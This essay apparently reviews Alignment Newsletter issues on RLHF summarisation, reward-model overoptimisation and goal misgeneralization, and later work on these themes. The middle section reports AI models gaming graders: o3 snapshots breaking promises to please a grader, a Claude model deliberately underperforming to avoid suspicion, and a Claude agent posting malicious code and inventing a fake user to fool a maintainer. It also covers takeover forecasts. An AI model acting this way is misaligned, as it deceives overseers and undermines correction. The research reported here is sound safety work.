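The summaries improved a great deal. Labelers preferred those from a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. A model with 6.7 billion parameters did better still, winning about 65% of the time after a correction for its longer summaries. It also did well on news articles without any training on news. It copied no more than its supervised counterpart, with 46% of its Reddit summaries matching the post on a measure of overlapping word pairs, compared with 49%. Better labels can't explain all of the improvement, because the models were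 also larger and started from supervised fine-tuning, which had already reduced copying in 2019.

Stiennon and colleagues also found evidence that partly supports the 2019 labelers' judgments. Their own, more carefully trained labelers also preferred the first three sentences of a news article (lead-3) to the reference summary. Expecting a mistake, the researchers read the 20 cases out of 143 where the preference was strongest. In 13 of them the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it included information that wasn't in the article. The references were highlights from the news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. So on news, some of what looked like lazy judging in 2019 was probably a reasonable response to poor references. On Reddit, however, simple copying did badly with the 2020 labelers, whereas the 2019 labelers had preferred lead-3 to the reference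 on 97% of posts. The 2020 team had filtered the posts for quality, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole reversal.

The automated metric ROUGE agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, which is chance level, on summaries from models trained on human feedback. Training towards ROUGE also stopped improving summaries sooner, and at a lower quality, than training towards the learned reward.

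As the researchers weakened the KL penalty, summaries improved and then got worse, until a higher score from the reward model predicted that people would like a summary less. The reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the improved version higher less than two-thirds of the time, while other people preferred it about three-quarters of the time. Shah noted both lessons in his draft newsletter entry on this paper. He wrote that data quality becomes very important, a point missing from the 2019 entry, and that even a very large model doesn't make it safe to optimise the reward without limit.

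### Models that aim at the grader

Preference training later made language models much more useful, as the InstructGPT results showed. In a 2026 interview summarised by Zershaaneh Qureshi, the alignment researcher Owain Evans counted today's broadly helpful chatbots as a success for existing alignment techniques. Evans also thought those techniques were nowhere near reliable enough for more capable systems that people trust with higher stakes.

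One reason for doubt is that a policy learns whatever its judges reward, and those judges aren't always careful labelers. In the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter people, some of the reward came from users pressing a thumbs-up button. By 2026 there was also evidence that models work out what their graders reward and act on that.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. The GPT-2 summariser almost certainly wasn't a reward-seeker. It copied because copying had scored well, and nothing suggests that it represented its labelers at all. The distinction matters because a reward-seeker may behave differently once it believes that nobody is grading, whereas a model that copies out of habit will go on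 copying.

Ordinary tests can't distinguish a reward-seeker from a model that wants what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore trained two copies of the same model on different invented documents to change what each believed. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that valued honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. They used training because a model that reads such a claim in its prompt may not believe it, or may recognise a test. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. OpenAI also presented the study on its alignment blog, under the title *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*.

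The models were snapshots of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, taken during a training run without safety training. A late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader wanted the task finished, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader wanted honesty. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points as reinforcement learning went on. Across 14 coding evaluations, later snapshots also tended to side more with the grader on trivial matters such as quotation mark style, while their preferences between other parties changed little.

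These snapshots are not the o3 that OpenAI released, and the grader in the documents was automated, so the study doesn't show that chatbots deceive human labelers. It does suggest that better judging, the remedy of 2020, won't be enough. Better judging removes the reward for copying or flattery, but a reward-seeker that correctly predicts a good judge still gets full reward, so training doesn't push it to change. Højmark and colleagues expect such a model to misbehave where oversight is missing or mistaken. They cite signs of similar behaviour elsewhere, including a Claude model from Anthropic that obtained the correct answers to a task and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

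Paul Christiano, who worked on the 2017, 2019 and 2020 papers, now draws a much bleaker conclusion. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that in lectures in Toronto in November 2026 he warned of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He meant that AI systems would be in charge and people couldn't stop them. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him putting the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. According to Field, Christiano and his host, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, both described RLHF as a "temporary band-aid, not a cure", because it teaches models to get high scores rather than to help people.

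Christiano's main example was a Claude agent that the UK AI Security Institute had been testing. It posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge, and when a human maintainer blocked it, it invented a fake user to vouch for the code. The agent deceived the person checking its work, but this doesn't show that preference training was the cause. Neither this case nor the o3 study can support a figure like one in two, which is Christiano's own judgment. He does think better grading is worth having. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published the following week (Patel, 2026), he expects it to help for the next few generations of models, but gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

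## What other alignment and strategy work did the issues cover?

The GPT-2 summariser copied sentences because people rewarded copying. A model can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is correct, and much of the alignment work in issues #66 and #67 was about this problem.

### Capable systems with the wrong goal

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) had coined the term mesa-optimization that June. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches for ways to reach some objective. Vladimir Mikulik, a co-author, explained the idea with a bottle cap, which people have optimized to keep liquid in but which doesn't optimize anything itself. A mesa-optimizer may pursue an objective that only happened to produce good scores in training.

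Mikulik's *2-D Robustness*, a highlight of issue #66, applied this to robustness, which people usually treat as one quantity, the degree to which a system keeps working in situations unlike its training. Mikulik split it into robust capabilities, without which a system breaks, and robust alignment. A system with only robust capabilities might competently hinder people's attempts to shut it down. Greater robustness can therefore make a system more dangerous, and we might prefer some systems to be totally confused. Mikulik admitted that there was no obvious way to measure either dimension.

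Shah strongly agreed with the distinction, but he didn't think it needed mesa-optimizers. In Alignment Newsletter #66, he preferred to ask only whether a model stays capable while its goal goes wrong. He thought it was a "much hairier question" whether the model performs a search internally.

### The keys-and-chests maze

Issue #67 opened with Evan Hubinger's proposal to produce this failure on purpose. Researchers would use ordinary reinforcement learning to train a network able to learn to search, in an environment with several proxies, which are goals that lead to much the same behaviour as the intended one during training. They would then test the network where the proxies call for different actions, to see which one it follows. The proxies shouldn't be identical in training, and there should be few enough that researchers can tell which one the network learned.

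Matthew Barnett suggested a maze environment containing keys and chests. The agent picks up a key by walking over it and opens a chest by walking into it with a key, which uses up the key. It gets a reward only for opening chests.

Suppose every training maze has three keys and ten chests. Keys are scarce, so the agent can open at most three chests, and it will usually run into a chest on the way to the next key. An agent that cares only about collecting keys will therefore earn almost as much reward as one that cares about chests, and training will do little to favor either. In a maze with ten keys and three chests, the agent needs only three keys, but one with an urge to collect them will go after the other seven too and may ignore the chests. Barnett compared this to people's appetite for food, which evolved when food was scarce and persists now that it is abundant.

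Shah had been working on a similar proposal and was enthusiastic, with reservations. He wanted a more complex environment, such as Minecraft, because a maze might not persuade anyone that the problem would arise in realistic settings. He also expected the network to learn a collection of heuristics that looked, from outside, like the pursuit of some proxy, rather than to have a separate part that computed its objective. This made him less interested than Hubinger in what makes a proxy easy to learn, such as how hard it is to compute. But he thought the maze would be a great place to start. He wrote in Alignment Newsletter #67 that when an agent has to do one thing to get another, it seemed "particularly likely" that even the systems of 2019 would learn to pursue the first.

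### What the agents did

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran Barnett's experiment and several like it. They trained agents on simple video games with PPO, the algorithm OpenAI had used to fine-tune GPT-2.

| Game | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is always at the right-hand end | The coin can be anywhere | Ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin |
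| Maze with cheese | The cheese is always in the top right corner | The cheese can be anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze with shapes | The target is a yellow line | The maze has a red line and a yellow gem | Usually chose the gem (89% of the time) |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest |

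Barnett's prediction was about right, though the failure was milder than it might have been. The agent still opened chests, and lost reward mainly through delay and distraction. Once it had collected keys, it sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach them where they were displayed in a corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggested that keys were an easier goal to learn because the agent collected keys more often than it opened chests.

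They also proposed a way to distinguish Mikulik's two kinds of failure. They calculated how likely the agent's path would be if the agent were heading for a goal, averaged over the possible goals, and compared that with the path's likelihood under simple programs that only react to what is in front of them. If the first likelihood is higher and the reward is low, the agent has kept its capabilities but has the wrong goal. In a small grid, this method gave a probability above 99.9% that a path to the target's old position was goal-directed, and about 7% for a path where the agent got stuck. But the researchers had constructed those paths, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

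Langosco and colleagues acknowledged that none of this showed the agents were mesa-optimizers. Shah had been right that researchers could study how agents learn the wrong goal without settling that question. He later worked on the problem directly, repeating the coin experiment with Varma and other colleagues in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). Agents that had seen coins throughout the last fifth of each level learned to find them anywhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin agent as its example of a model that draws the wrong general lesson from training.

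More varied training helps only if the designers include the right kind of variety. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) returned to the keys and chests. Most of their training mazes had three keys and ten chests, and a few had ten keys and three chests. With ordinary training, the agents kept putting too much effort into keys until the share of mazes with ten keys reached about 10%. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels had been enough to prevent most of the problem.

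Rare exceptions have little effect on training because they barely change the average score. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the proxy differs from the true goal on a fraction α of the training levels. An agent that follows the proxy on those levels and plays perfectly on the rest loses at most α on average. If α is 0.01, the agent is within 0.01 of the best possible average, and training may stop there.

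Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore trained agents to minimise their worst-case regret, which is the gap between their score and the best score anyone could get. For a policy π on level θ, with V as the expected score, the regret is

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

where the maximum is over all possible policies π′. A second program looks for levels with high regret and gives the agent more of them. A key-hoarder has high regret in mazes full of keys, so it keeps getting those mazes until it learns to stop. The researchers proved that an agent within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best possible score on any mix of the available levels.

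The second program needs a figure for the best possible score. When the researchers supplied the exact figure, their most flexible version worked in all three environments, even when only one training level in 100,000 exposed the proxy. When it used the best score so far instead, it did worse on keys and chests than ordinary training. Agents rarely do well by chance in a maze with few chests, so the program underestimated how much better they could have done.

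The newest maze experiments train agents on one goal and then another, much as chatbots go through several stages of training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to find objects of a particular shape and colour, then gave them choices between pairs of objects. The agents' preferences were consistent enough that giving each object a single score predicted the more popular of two objects in about 90% of pairs the researchers had held back. After training on a second goal, agents still had some preference for features of the first, even when the second goal didn't share them. When the two goals did share a feature, the agents' preference for it grew stronger and they learned less about the second goal's new features.

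This partly answers Hubinger's question about which proxies a network will learn, but the results conflict. Brown and Young's agents usually relied more on shape than colour, whereas the 2021 agent favoured colour, choosing the yellow gem over the red line. Both sets of experiments also used small networks in simple games, so Shah's reservation about realism still applies.

A language model that nobody trained in the maze behaves similarly. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) described grids in text to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and asked it to reach a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key and got through. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. It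 may simply have learned from its training text that keys tend to be useful. This result is weaker than Barnett's because there is no training reward to compare with the behaviour. The o3 study by Højmark and colleagues is closer to the maze, because it separated what the grader would reward from what the developers wanted, much as Barnett separated keys from chests.

People can also confuse means with ends when they design the reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a simple example in which rewarding a means even slightly leads to very bad results. In Barnett's maze, the equivalent would be a small reward for each key. The agent's behavior would look much the same, but the agent would be doing what its designers had asked.

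### Impact as a change in what people can attain

Issue #68 took its title from Alex Turner's work on impact. Researchers had hoped to make AI systems safer by penalising them for large side effects, which requires measuring those effects. Earlier proposals measured changes in the state of the world. Turner argued that an event has an impact on someone if it changes their ability to get what they want, compared with what they expected. He uses "attainable utility" to mean how well an agent could achieve a given goal from its present situation.

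A burglary moves some valuables from one house to another. That change in the world is the same for everyone, but its impact is large for the owner, who didn't expect it, and small for a burglar who was sure of success and already counted on having the valuables. If the burglar had doubts, success or failure would matter more. Some events, such as gaining money, affect nearly everyone's prospects, whatever they want, and Turner called this objective impact.

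Shah found the definition intuitive, but he had long been pessimistic about using impact measures for safety. In Alignment Newsletter #68, he wrote that it was difficult for a measure to prevent catastrophes and leave the AI able to do something useful without depending on human values. Curing a disease and spreading one both change many lives, and it is hard to design a measure that allows one and forbids the other without referring to what people value. Turner's definition avoids this objection by referring to values, but then somebody has to tell the AI what they are. Shah saw a possible compromise in penalising only objective impact. That might prevent catastrophes and still permit small tasks, though it would rule out using AI for anything big.

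Turner was already wary of simple rewards. In another post in the same issue, he imagines rewarding a robot for seeing blue, in the hope that it will gather all the blue blocks in one room. This works if the robot can only move blocks, but if it also has a brush and some blue paint, it could paint things blue instead.

Turner's later doubts went further. By 2022 he was arguing that alignment researchers, himself included, had been too quick to treat reward as the goal of a trained agent. Reward changes how an agent makes decisions during training, but the agent may end up pursuing something else. This is a problem for impact measures because an agent trained with a penalty for impact won't necessarily have low impact as a goal. It might learn to avoid whatever happened to trigger the penalty in training, much as Barnett's agent learned to seek keys.

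### Competing with unaligned AI

Paul Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption", in issue #65, concerns what happens if some AI systems do have the wrong goals. Christiano argued that people could copy the strategy of an AI with one fixed goal to gain flexible influence, meaning resources and power useful for many purposes. This was his answer to the advantage that such an AI seems to have over people who are still working out what they want.

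Suppose people and their aligned AI systems control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. The people could split into 99 groups with 1% each, and each group could do whatever the unaligned AI does. The 99 groups and the AI would then all have the same prospects, so the people should expect to keep 99% of the total. They could probably do better by cooperating, for instance to shut down the unaligned AI.

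Christiano discussed ten ways this could fail, apart from a failure to solve alignment. One is that the unaligned AI threatens to kill people, who can't simply copy the threat because the AI may be less fragile.

In Alignment Newsletter #65, Shah accepted that people who had solved alignment, held 99% of resources and weren't fighting one another would probably keep their share. He was "a little confused" about how they would get there, though it could happen if AI developed gradually, many groups had it, and a few systems went wrong by accident or through malice. He mostly worried that people would deploy AI systems without having solved alignment, in which case he expected the unaligned systems to end up with most of the resources. The argument is seriously limited because it has little bearing on the situation that worried him most.

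Issue #66 covered a related problem, competition between AI companies. Amanda Askell and colleagues modelled it as a game in which each company either develops AI responsibly or cuts corners. Companies are more likely to cooperate if, among other things, they trust one another and have little to gain from being the only one to cut corners. Nicholas, the newsletter's summariser, objected that real companies interact repeatedly and can respond to past behaviour, whereas the paper's model has only one round. He added that repetition helps only if companies can see what their rivals did, so transparency about safety matters as well.

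### Surveys and forecasts

Andrew Critch had a proposal for another kind of coordination failure, in which everyone assumes someone else will deal with a problem. Surveys usually ask AI researchers to predict the effects of their technology. Critch wanted them also to ask what respondents planned to do and what they thought others would do. If researchers expected a third of their colleagues to work on safety, say, but only one in twenty planned to, the survey would show the gap. It could also show that too many people were about to work on the same problem. Shah liked that this would show people an inconsistency in their own beliefs without arguing for anything. He warned that the researchers who answered might not be the ones whose actions they were predicting.

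Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber worked on making AI forecasts easier to judge, since a forecast is useless if people can't agree later whether it came true. Their AI Forecasting Dictionary precisely defined common terms, with examples of what did and didn't count. They also published a database of 76 questions about AI progress, with detailed rules for deciding the answers.

A forecasting question with precise rules can still measure the wrong thing. For example, a benchmark may go unbeaten for years because nobody tries to beat it, which reveals little about what AI can do. Lagerros and Goldhaber set up a resolution council for such cases. A forecaster could predict whether the council would say, in 2021, that the methods available then could beat the benchmark. This question is closer to what people want to know, but its answer depends on the council's judgment.

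### Learning from play and competition

The highlight of issue #65 was a robotics paper by Corey Lynch and colleagues. The researchers recorded people playing with a robot's controls, with no particular task in mind. They did this because demonstrating every task to a robot takes a lot of work, and a robot that moves at random will almost never put a block in a drawer.

Their model learned to compress a stretch of play into a "plan", a list of numbers from which it could reproduce the actions. It also learned to predict the plan from only the first and last moments of the stretch. Training reduced the difference between the two versions of the plan, measured by KL divergence, the same measure used to keep GPT-2 close to its original version. The robot could then predict a plan from its current situation and a desired one, and carry it out. The model did better on a range of tasks than models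 trained on demonstrations of each task.

The same issue covered OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, which learned without human examples. Bowen Baker and colleagues put teams of hiders and seekers in a simulated world with walls, ramps and boxes. The hiders learned to build shelters, so the seekers used ramps to climb in, and the hiders responded by locking the ramps in place. The seekers then learned to ride on top of boxes to reach the hiders, and the hiders began locking the boxes too.

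The researchers hoped that such competition would teach general skills. On five new tasks, the agents learned only slightly faster than agents trained from scratch or through a reward for curiosity. Shah suggested this was because each new strategy beat all the earlier ones, so an agent could forget its old skills without losing. He thought an agent might have retained more if it had needed to recognise which strategy its opponent was using.

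Issue #66 covered work by Ethan Perez and colleagues, who tested competition between models on a task closer to OpenAI's plans for debate. A judge model had to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage it couldn't see in full. Other models each argued for one answer by choosing sentences from the passage to show the judge. With their help, the judge did better on passages that were longer or harder than those it had trained on. Asya, who wrote the summary, thought this was a real achievement but was reluctant to conclude much about debate in general. The models could only quote the passage, so they couldn't invent bad arguments. In OpenAI's experiments with human preferences, GPT-2 could write its own text but had no opponent to point out its mistakes.
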